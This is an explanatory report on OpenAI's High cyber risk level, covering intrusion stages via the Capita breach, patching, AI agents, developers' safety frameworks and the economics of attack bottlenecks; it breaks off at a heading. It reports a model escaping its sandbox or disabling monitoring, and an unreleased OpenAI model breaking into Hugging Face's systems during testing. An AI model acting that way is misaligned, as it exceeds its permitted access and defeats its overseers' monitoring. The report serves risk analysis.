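# Automated end-to-end cyber operations as a frontier AI risk level: removing the bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks

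## How a network intrusion works, and how AI developers set risk levels

Several companies that build large AI models publish rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, including rules on cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has collected its members' wording. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts a model in the lower of its two cyber risk levels if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is the scarce input, usually skilled human time, that limits how many attacks someone can run in a given period. Scaling means running more attacks, or attacking more targets, without a matching increase in people or money.

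Hackers have always used software, and a chatbot that explains an error message to one of them is another such tool. An AI system becomes more than a hacker's tool when it can be used to run attacks in bulk. The Frontier Model Forum draws the line at systems that plan, carry out and adapt attacks without guidance. Such a system could work around the clock against many targets at once, whereas a human operator with an AI assistant needs to rest. Judging how close a given system is to that line requires some knowledge of what an intruder does.

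### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, currently sorted into 15 tactics, each a goal that an attacker pursues. Seven stages are enough to follow an ordinary intrusion. A well-documented example is the March 2023 attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £14m for the attack, and its *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* contains a timeline that is in places exact to the minute.

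Attacks often begin with *reconnaissance*, the gathering of information about a target. The notice records none at Capita. The intruder gained *first access* when an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file at 07:52 on 22 March, most likely from a website that installed it without the employee noticing. Such a website can infect the computer of anyone who visits, so there may have been no reconnaissance. The file let the intruder bring in further software that kept a way into the network open, which gave the attack its *foothold*.

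The intruder also went after *credentials*, meaning account names and passwords. At 13:06 the next day, Capita's security software detected malware decrypting the passwords saved in the computer's browsers. The intruder already had *higher privileges* by then, having logged on at 12:21 on the first day, four and a half hours after getting in, with an administrator account that controlled a whole section of the network. From 24 to 28 March the intruder *moved between machines* and searched for systems that held personal data. The intruder then carried out the *objective*, copying out nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March. In the early hours of 31 March, the intruder released ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them, and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts. The whole intrusion took less than nine days.

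The stages don't always happen in order. At Capita, the intruders logged in as an administrator a day before the first recorded theft of passwords. Intruders also commonly repeat the middle stages several times, using passwords found on one machine to get into others.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these stages need a skilled person, but the way criminals divide the work is a fair guide. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes groups that gain footholds with simple methods such as malicious advertisements, then hand them over to other groups that carry out the damaging part. The median time between first access and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software in advance. Help Net Security's *Verizon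 DBIR* (2026), which covers the yearly breach report of the telecoms company Verizon, describes a similar division of work in which ransomware gangs buy access and concentrate on gaining privileges, moving through the network, deploying the ransomware and extorting the victim.

Criminals can therefore mass-produce and sell the simpler kind of access. The middle of the operation has been hard to mass-produce because every network has its own arrangement of machines and accounts, and someone has to look at what is there and decide what to try next. Kutscher calls this part "hands-on-keyboard operations". The other step that requires skill is finding a new flaw in well-defended software and working out how to use it.

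### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Such a flaw, called a *vulnerability*, is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. Exploits are now the most common way for attackers to get in. They were the entry point in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) put the share at 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

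Help Net Security attributed that change to slow repairs rather than to AI. It pointed out that the breaches in the report, which date from November 2024 to October 2025, came before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Verizon's announcement does say that attackers use AI to cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

Software makers fix a vulnerability by releasing a patch, a corrected version of the software. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, so there is no patch for owners to install. Google's threat researchers use a slightly different definition, counting any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 such zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts include only zero-days that someone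 detected and disclosed.

Zero-days have mostly belonged to well-funded organisations. Of the 2025 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues could attribute to a user, commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, accounted for the most, ahead of state espionage groups. China-linked groups used at least ten. Groups that were probably or certainly seeking money used nine, close to the previous high.

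Ordinary attackers can do without zero-days because organisations take a long time to install patches. Help Net Security reported Verizon data showing that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. Ryan Dewhurst, who runs a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, explained some of the delay in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026). About 200 new vulnerabilities enter the public catalogue every day, and an organisation has to work out which of its machines have the flaw and who is responsible for them, then get the change approved. In the meantime, a firewall rule can block the known attack.

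Attackers usually act well before 43 days have passed. Once a patch is out, they can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Dewhurst, who sells data on the problem and so may overstate it, said that attackers use AI to speed up this comparison. Most exploitation begins within days of a flaw becoming public, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mandiant estimates an average time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. The average can be negative because zero-days are exploited before a patch exists. The two figures are measured from different starting points and should not be compared directly, but by either measure the typical owner installs the patch weeks too late.

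The US government has responded by shortening the deadline. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal agencies, ordered those agencies to fix the riskiest flaws within three days, where two to three weeks had been usual. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) listed four criteria, of which a flaw must meet at least three:

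- the vulnerable software is connected to the internet;
- attackers are already known to be exploiting the flaw;
- an attacker can exploit it by automated means;
- exploiting it gives partial or total control of the system.

The third criterion concerns bulk attacks. iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, telling reporters that defenders cannot take weeks to fix systems that can be "autonomously exploited en masse". At one agency CISA examined, 1% of the vulnerabilities would fall under the three-day rule and more than 60% could wait for the next routine update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

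### What "hardened" means

Risk levels for AI often refer to *hardened* targets, which in practice means systems with current patches, access controls and monitoring. No developer's framework gives an exact standard for hardening, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is limited agreement even on what "best practice" security is.

A large company with written security policies can still be an easy target if it does not harden its network, as Capita's breach shows. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists the failings. Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, which let the intruder move from one part of the network to others, and people had flagged this weakness at least three times. The security team was understaffed. An alarm went off within ten minutes of the first access, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer,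 against a target of one hour. Capita had run only one penetration test on some systems holding millions of records, when they were new.

Hardening does not make a system safe either. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* describes an attack in October 2026 on a remote-access device that had every available patch. The attacker combined three flaws to take complete control of the device, and about a week later the maker still had no fix for one of them. A claim that an AI system can or cannot break into "hardened" targets therefore means little unless we know which defences were in place and whether anyone was monitoring the alarms.

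### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, it cannot open a file or contact another computer. Developers turn it into an *agent* by adding a *harness*, software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act repeatedly. A tool might be a web browser or a command line that runs the model's output as commands.

The arrangement works as a loop. A person writes a goal, and the harness sends it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model produces a request to use one of them, for instance to list the machines on a test network. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model produces another request based on that result. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

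Automated attacks are much older than language models. The Morris Worm of 1988 copied itself from machine to machine without a human operator. But a worm repeats the steps its author wrote, and stops where they do not work. An AI agent bases each step on the result of the previous one, and the middle stages of an intrusion have required people to make this kind of adjustment.

Agents vary in how much of a human operator's work they replace. A person may approve every command, or step in only when the agent gets stuck. End-to-end automation is the extreme case, in which the system carries an operation from a stated goal to completion and no one directs the steps. The same model can run under close supervision or without any direction. Its performance also depends on the harness, because a model that loses track of earlier results or lacks a tool it needs will fail at tasks it could otherwise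 complete. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The published rules mentioned at the start are called safety frameworks. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. They began as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something similar from its signatories.

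A framework starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what with an AI system and what damage would follow. From this the developer derives a *capability threshold*, which describes something the model could do, or help a person do, that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely. The developer then tests whether its models reach the threshold. If one does, the developer applies safeguards that the framework names in advance. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get from the model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at its lower level, and during development as well at its upper level. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed also set conditions for calling off a release, and eight set conditions for halting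 development.

The Frontier Model Forum found that most cyberattack thresholds are variations on two ideas. The first is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than without it. A model crosses this kind of threshold if it lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks. The second is an AI system that carries out a whole attack without human intervention.

Capability is a compromise among the measures developers could use to set risk levels. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always make a model more dangerous. Risk itself, the likelihood of harm multiplied by its size, matters most, but the Frontier Model Forum judges it too uncertain to estimate reliably. Some developers, including Meta, start from outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, though realistic scenarios are hard to define.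 Developers can at least test a model's capabilities before anyone outside the company uses it.

That timing is the main argument for acting before any harm has occurred. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a rule that required proof of harm on this scale could not prevent the first case. Incident records also arrive late. The data in Verizon's May 2026 report ends in October 2025, and Kutscher, reviewing Mandiant's investigations, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model can learn little from either source about what that model will make possible.

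The drawback of a threshold of this kind is that it measures ability without showing whether damage will follow. Attackers may not get hold of the model, or may fail against real defences. The safeguards also hinder defenders, who need the same skills to find and fix flaws. The Frontier Model Forum lists how test performance translates into risk among the questions that developers have yet to answer.

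## What the risk level says: OpenAI's text and the versions of other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a High cyber risk in one sentence in a table. The current text is the framework's second version, dated 15 April 2025. It tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and gives each a High and a Critical level.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", "including by" either of two routes, called here the whole-operation route and the vulnerability route. The first is "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". The second is "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

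OpenAI does not define these terms alongside the level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the test results and uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a level. Senior management can reject its recommendations. In practice, the panel decides what the terms mean, and outsiders can rely only on the text.

### The definition, clause by clause

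OpenAI does not specify which bottleneck it means by "removes existing bottlenecks," but the first version of its framework, a beta published in December 2023, contains some candidates (OpenAI, 2023). It called translation and other non-programming work a sizable bottleneck for attackers. It also described executing an attack as a scarce skill that people mostly learn from experience, and valuable exploits against well-defended systems as scarce. Each candidate would require a different test. Chatbots can translate a fraudulent email, and OpenAI put that kind of help at the lowest of its 2023 levels, so the bottleneck in the current definition is presumably one of the other two.

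Read literally, "removes" requires that the scarce input stop limiting the number of attacks. A model that halved the skilled labour needed per attack would only ease the bottleneck. "Existing" needs a date, but the cyber definition gives none. OpenAI's biological definition compares the model with tools available in 2021, and its self-improvement definition uses researchers' 2024 baseline. If "existing" means existing on the day of the test, the baseline changes every year, and a model could fall outside the level because an earlier one had already removed the bottleneck.

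The definition sets no threshold for "scaling," such as a number of targets, a cost per attack or a number of attacks per operator, so both a doubling of attacks and a thousandfold increase would count. OpenAI does use figures in its Critical level for self-improvement, where one measure is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

The words "including by" in OpenAI's definition of High normally introduce examples, so a model could reach High by some other route. It might let one operator supervise fifty intrusions at once but still need that person's help with the hard steps. Two other passages in the framework support this reading. OpenAI describes the cybersecurity category as a model's ability to "assist" with tools and operations, and it describes thresholds in general as covering both what a model can help someone do and what it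 can do alone.

The text supports the broader reading of the level better than the narrower one, and OpenAI itself described the level more loosely in December 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, takes the narrower view that the level "requires 'automating'". On that view, the level could miss a model that gave human attackers a massive boost before it could automate anything. The worry is reasonable because both routes OpenAI lists begin with "automating".

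The same wording can also exclude models, because it presents the routes as ways of removing a bottleneck. Automation that removes none should not count. For example, a model might be able to complete an intrusion unaided but need a month of expensive computing for each one. It would have automated the operation, but using skilled people would still be cheaper. It is unclear whether OpenAI would rate such a model High.

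OpenAI's text joins the two routes to this level with "OR", so a model needs to meet only one. Two models can therefore share the rating with little overlap in what they can do. A model that finds and exploits flaws in bulk meets the level even if it is useless once inside a network, where an intruder has to find credentials and move between machines. So does a model that runs whole intrusions but relies entirely on stolen passwords and well-known flaws.

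OpenAI does not state how much human help is compatible with "automating end-to-end." This omission is odd because its 2023 text for the same level included the phrase "without human intervention" in both routes, and the current Critical level still does. A model that runs for ten hours and needs a person to answer two questions has automated almost everything, but even that little help matters when skilled human time is scarce. If each of a thousand simultaneous operations needs ten minutes of an expert's attention, the expert has about 167 hours of work. The definition also does not specify where an operation starts and ends. An attack could start from a company's name or from an address inside its network, and stealing one file is easier than encrypting every server without setting off an alarm.

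In the phrase "reasonably hardened," "hardened" has no exact standard, and "reasonably" makes it vaguer. Capita had alarms and security software, but also administrator accounts that let an intruder move freely through a whole section of the network. Assessors could disagree about whether that was reasonably hardened or negligent. Their interpretation affects the result of any test, because the people who build a test network decide how well to defend it.

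"Operationally relevant" presumably means useful in a real attack, unlike a flaw that crashes a program and gives an intruder nothing. OpenAI does not explicitly require the flaw to be new, so a model might qualify by finding machines with known, unpatched flaws and exploiting them, as much ordinary cybercrime does. But the word "discovery" might restrict the route to flaws that nobody had found before. The ability to find and exploit known flaws is much more common than the ability to discover new ones, and software that scans for known flaws is older than language models.

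### The harm OpenAI attaches to the level

The framework lists the harm that could follow from each risk level next to its definition. For High, OpenAI wrote that removing bottlenecks "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by automating and scaling "the volume of existing cyberattacks". Attackers would do what they do now, but more often, and defenders who can cope with today's number of incidents might not cope with many times that number. The framework doesn't estimate how many more attacks would upset the balance.

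The column also includes a second risk, that the model itself could evade its developer's controls. Developers run models in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits which files, tools and networks the model can reach, and they monitor what the model does there. A model that is good at hacking may also be good at escaping the sandbox or disabling the monitoring. OpenAI warned that such a model could compromise the company's ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". If the company cannot trust its test environment, its ratings for biological weapons or self-improvement are unreliable too.

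OpenAI tied this worry to what it calls long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The framework treats long-range autonomy as a subject of research and sets no High or Critical level for it. The number of attacks doesn't matter here, because one successful escape is enough to do the damage. The High level for cybersecurity therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, as well as safeguards against malicious customers.

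In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach is a real example of the second worry, though the damage was far below what the framework calls severe.

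### Severe harm and the "net new" criterion

The framework is meant only for severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

The $200bn figure is an awkward fit for a risk level that concerns a higher volume of the same kinds of attack. If each successful attack did $10m of damage, an illustrative number, attackers would need 20,000 successes to reach it. OpenAI does not state whether it would add together the damage from separate attacks. If it would, enough ordinary ransomware attacks could qualify. Otherwise, a single attack would have to cause the severe harm by happening to hit something vital, and a higher volume matters because it gives attackers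 more chances to do so.

OpenAI uses a money figure at least 200 times smaller in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1bn of property damage or losses. But the losses must arise from "a single incident", so a hundred unconnected attacks at $10m each would not obviously reach the threshold, even though they add up to $1bn.

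OpenAI tracks a category only if the harm is severe, plausible, measurable, *net new*, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Net new means that nobody could cause the harm with existing tools and without advanced AI. OpenAI gives 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as an example of a cutoff date for existing tools.

More ransomware can count as a "net new" risk under OpenAI's criterion, even though criminals already had ransomware in 2021. The criterion requires that the outcome was out of reach as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If three people with a small budget attacked a thousand hospitals in a week, the outcome would be new in all three respects, even if each attack copied a method from 2019.

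OpenAI uses the criterion to decide which categories to track, not to assess each model, so the 2021 date does not automatically apply to the word "existing" in the High definition. Applying it there would still be sensible, because a fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as models improve.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

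### High against Critical

OpenAI's general rule is that High models significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing means, while Critical models bring a meaningful risk of severe harm by a new means "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a High model enables more attacks of the kinds defenders already know, while a Critical model could enable attacks they have not seen and cannot easily prepare for.

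The Critical definition also has two routes. In the first, a model equipped with tools works without human intervention to find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and it builds working exploits for flaws "of all severity levels". In the second, it devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI explained that exploits for all software could allow a lone actor to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

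A High model can also find new vulnerabilities, since "discovery" surely includes them, so finding them does not cleanly separate High from Critical. For vulnerabilities, the levels differ in how many systems the model can break, how important those systems are and how well their owners defend them. For whole operations, they differ in whether the model devises a new strategy itself. A model that ran a standard ransomware attack from start to finish would therefore be High, even if it had no help.

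OpenAI defines neither "novel" nor "reasonably hardened". Most intrusions combine old techniques in new ways, so an assessor has to decide when a combination counts as a novel strategy. OpenAI also gives no number for "many" critical systems.

The commentary on version 2 says the Critical level sounds "extremely high". Less than seventeen months after version 2 came out, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, paraphrases the level in plainer words, saying that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover unknown flaws and work out how to use them against a wide range of well-protected systems, "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to satisfy than the framework's definition, because it allows a person to guide some of the steps, which is still intervening. The paraphrase also omits "critical" before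 "systems" and the requirement to cover all severity levels. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for a general audience.

### What changed after the 2023 version

The 2023 beta had four cyber levels, from lowest to highest: Low, Medium, High and Critical. At Low, the model helped only with non-programming work such as translation. At Medium, it made operators more productive at key tasks, and OpenAI suggested saving more than half their time as a possible measure. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025, saying they had played no part in its decisions. The beta's rules support this, since they allowed the company to release a model at Medium.

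Removing Medium still changes what the framework measures. Medium was the only cyber level that OpenAI defined by how much faster a human attacker could work, and the only one that included a number. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to replace or speed up a professional would improve "the quality or quantity of attacks". Under version 2, a model that doubles a hacker's speed falls under the cyber rules only if someone concludes that it has removed a bottleneck.

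The table compares the main elements of High in both versions with the current Critical level.

| | High, 2023 | High, 2025 | Critical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | High-value, shown to work in principle | For "operationally relevant" flaws | Working zero-days of all severity levels |
| Targets | Hardened | Reasonably hardened | Hardened |
| What the model starts from | A detailed strategy | Not stated | A broad goal |
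| Methods | Possibly novel exploitation techniques | Existing attacks, according to the harm column | Novel strategies |
| Human intervention | None | Not stated | None, in the exploit route |

OpenAI's 2023 text already used the word "bottleneck", but only in its explanations. The company reasoned that help with weak or cheaply available vulnerabilities did not address a bottleneck for attackers, whereas high-value exploits would "unblock many" of them. In 2025 it moved the idea into the definition of the level, which changed from a list of things a model could do to a statement of how those things affect attackers, accompanied by the list.

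It is hard to tell whether this made High easier or harder to reach. The word "reasonably" lowers the standard for targets, and a model no longer has to work entirely alone. But in 2023 a tester could give a model a strategy and check whether the model carried it out. Under the 2025 text, testers also have to judge whether the result would remove a bottleneck in the outside world, which they can't determine from model tests alone.

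The Critical level changed less. The 2023 version required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which no one could have confirmed. The 2025 version requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead. The alternative criterion, about novel strategies, is the same in both.

### Other documents and other developers

OpenAI now has a second version of these definitions in its Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. Tier 2 corresponds to High and Tier 3 to Critical. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 repeats the bottleneck sentence but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the bottlenecks, whereas the High definition does not mention uplift.

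The examples for Tier 2 are more demanding than anything in the High definition. They include long campaigns that stay hidden, short aggressive ones, and consistency in avoiding discovery. They also include "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which weakens the contrast between existing attacks at the lower level and new ones at the upper level. Even Tier 1, the lowest tier, covers models that may give material technical help to active operations, provided that the methods are known.

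OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the governance document applies the framework's relevant parts to legal duties. If the two wordings led to different conclusions about a model, OpenAI would presumably follow the Preparedness Framework in its own decisions.

Google has moved in the opposite direction, away from automation. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, had two cyber thresholds: one for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, and one for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model would reach the uplift threshold if its help with high-impact attacks cut the attacker's costs or resources by a factor of ten or more. This was the closest any of these developers came to quantifying a bottleneck.

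Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a single cyber threshold and no cost figure. A model reaches the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google's list of changes for version 3.1 includes tighter security for models at the cyber threshold but no new definition, so the wording probably dates from version 3.0 in September 2025.

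Google's threshold is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it is based on expected harm, however that harm comes about. If the expected damage were large enough, the threshold would cover a model that ran a thousand attacks alone, and also one that coached a single expert through an attack on a power grid. But the threshold is nearly circular, because it defines a dangerous model by how much danger the model adds. Google attaches no figure to "severe" at this point, so the threshold's meaning depends on the tests. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021.

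Google is also more optimistic about defence. It argues that automated cyber-defence and adaptation by society could reduce the effect if someone stole such a model, so the most expensive protection for the model's weights is probably not justified. OpenAI's High level, by contrast, is based on the fear that automation will favour the attacker.

Meta's framework starts from outcomes. Version 1.1, issued in 2025 and since followed by version 2, lists the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network with best-practice protection. It also lists the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. These outcomes resemble OpenAI's two routes, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its five conditions. Meta rates a model High if it gives significant uplift towards one of the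 outcomes, and Critical if it uniquely enables one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had no binding cyber threshold in the May 2025 version of its policy. The policy listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation, and its wording covered both enhancing and automating sophisticated attacks. Anthropic published a new policy in 2026.

| Document and level | Names automation | Names uplift |
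|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, High | Yes, in both routes | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, Critical | Yes, as work without human intervention or from a broad goal | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 2 | Yes | Yes, for small organisations |
| Google, version 3.1 | No | Yes |
| Meta, version 1.1 (2025) | Yes, in the outcomes | Yes, in the grading |
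| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes, but no binding threshold | Yes, but no binding threshold |

Every text in the table includes at least one of the two ideas. Now that Google has dropped its factor of ten, none of them gives a figure for attacks per operator or cost per attack. One developer's rating therefore cannot be converted into another's. For example, a model that makes skilled attackers far more effective but leaves them in charge could meet Google's threshold and not OpenAI's, at least on the narrow reading of "including by".

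### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Axios added that most of the document dates to 2023. That description fits the Critical cyber level, but OpenAI reworked the High level in 2025.

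OpenAI's own announcement the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was more cautious. The company promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to better reflect the abilities of future models. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and the security of research environments. OpenAI did not mention a new definition of High or Critical.

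No new version appears to have come out by 2 December 2026, but OpenAI has published related documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out early guidelines for structured safety arguments during training. OpenAI was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards in research, internal use and public release, much of what the August announcement had promised to bring together. The existing levels were still in use in November, when NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported another Critical rating.

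Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, starting with whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal relates more to the concern about sandboxes and monitoring than to the volume of attacks, and it would not change the definition of High.

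The April 2025 wording therefore still appears to be in force. In that version, OpenAI stated that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". When it declared Astra Critical in September 2026, however, it linked to the announcement of the 2025 text.

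## What limits the number of attacks, and how automation lowers the cost

OpenAI's definition of its High level depends on the word "bottleneck". In the study of production, a bottleneck is the stage with the least capacity, which limits the output of the whole process. If the stages of an attack can handle c₁, c₂, …, cₙ attacks a week, the attacker can complete at most min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) attacks a week.

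In a hypothetical gang of three specialists, one breaks into networks and can manage ten a week. Another moves through them to the important machines and can manage three, and the last negotiates with victims and can manage five. The gang completes three attacks a week, and would still complete three if the first specialist doubled her pace. If software took over the second job and could handle a hundred networks a week, the gang would complete five, because negotiation would then be the bottleneck.

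Removing a bottleneck therefore makes some other input the limit on the number of attacks. The gain depends on how much spare capacity the other stages had. Here, a thirtyfold improvement in one stage raised output by two-thirds.

If instead everyone in the gang can do every job, no single stage limits them, and the number of attacks per week is their total weekly working hours divided by the hours each attack takes. Automating a fraction f of the work multiplies the number of attacks by 1/(1 − f), so automating half of it doubles the number, automating 90% multiplies it by ten and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent, so it matters that OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much human help is allowed.

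### What might be scarce

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers look for bottlenecks when building a threat model, and notes that they can occur at any stage of an attack. There are at least five possible bottlenecks.

Skilled attackers' time is the limit that most writers on AI have in mind. Learning to move through unfamiliar networks well takes years, and criminals can't advertise openly for staff.

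Vulnerabilities are scarce for an attacker who has to get into one specific well-defended system, but much less so for a gang that will attack any victim, because organisations leave known flaws unpatched for weeks.

Unlike skilled time, attention has to be available at a particular moment. The intruder at Capita could move slowly because the company was slow to act on its alarm, but someone running ten intrusions at once could easily miss the one where the defenders have started to respond.

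Turning access into money is hard. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, uses stolen bank passwords as an example. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concluded that recruiting mules, not stealing passwords, limited this kind of crime, and that this was why stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. His figures date from around 2010. Ransomware gangs have since avoided the need for mules by charging their victims directly, but they still have to negotiate, and some victims don't pay.

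The last possible limit on the number of attacks is the risk of arrest. Every attack leaves evidence and gives someone else a reason to investigate, so a gang may run fewer attacks than it could. Automating the hacking doesn't obviously reduce this risk, and running more attacks increases it.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet. Many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attributed this to how attackers' costs grow with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of targets less than doubles the cost. Once the infrastructure exists, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's report on Herley's work, *The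 Economics of Targeted Attacks*. In a non-scalable attack, someone has to put effort into each target, so doubling the targets doubles the cost.

An attacker's income is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the fraction who fall for the attack and V is the average sum taken from each victim. N is very small for a targeted attacker. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If a targeted attacker spends an hour on each person and values her time at the US minimum wage, $2,800 worth of her time covers only 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 emails in the spam campaign.

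A targeted attacker succeeds more often, but not nearly often enough to make up for the effort each target takes. Herley cited an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for one that used personal information, a 4.5-fold improvement. The attacker therefore has to find and target people who are worth far more than average. Everyone else can be careless about security without being targeted this way. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that unless the expected value is high, "there is little place for per-user effort".

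Criminals therefore had to choose between attacks that reached millions of people and attacks tailored to each victim. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted that AI would ease this trade-off between scale and effectiveness. They reasoned that an attack costs less when AI systems do work that used to require human labour and expertise, so more people can afford to carry it out, each of them can do so more often, and more targets become worth attacking. They expected the largest effect on labour-intensive attacks such as personalised phishing.

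In Herley's terms, software that does the per-target work gives a targeted attack the cost structure of spam. Brundage and colleagues were forecasting, however, and had little to measure in 2018, when AI could recognise images and play Go. They also left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

### When a target is worth attacking

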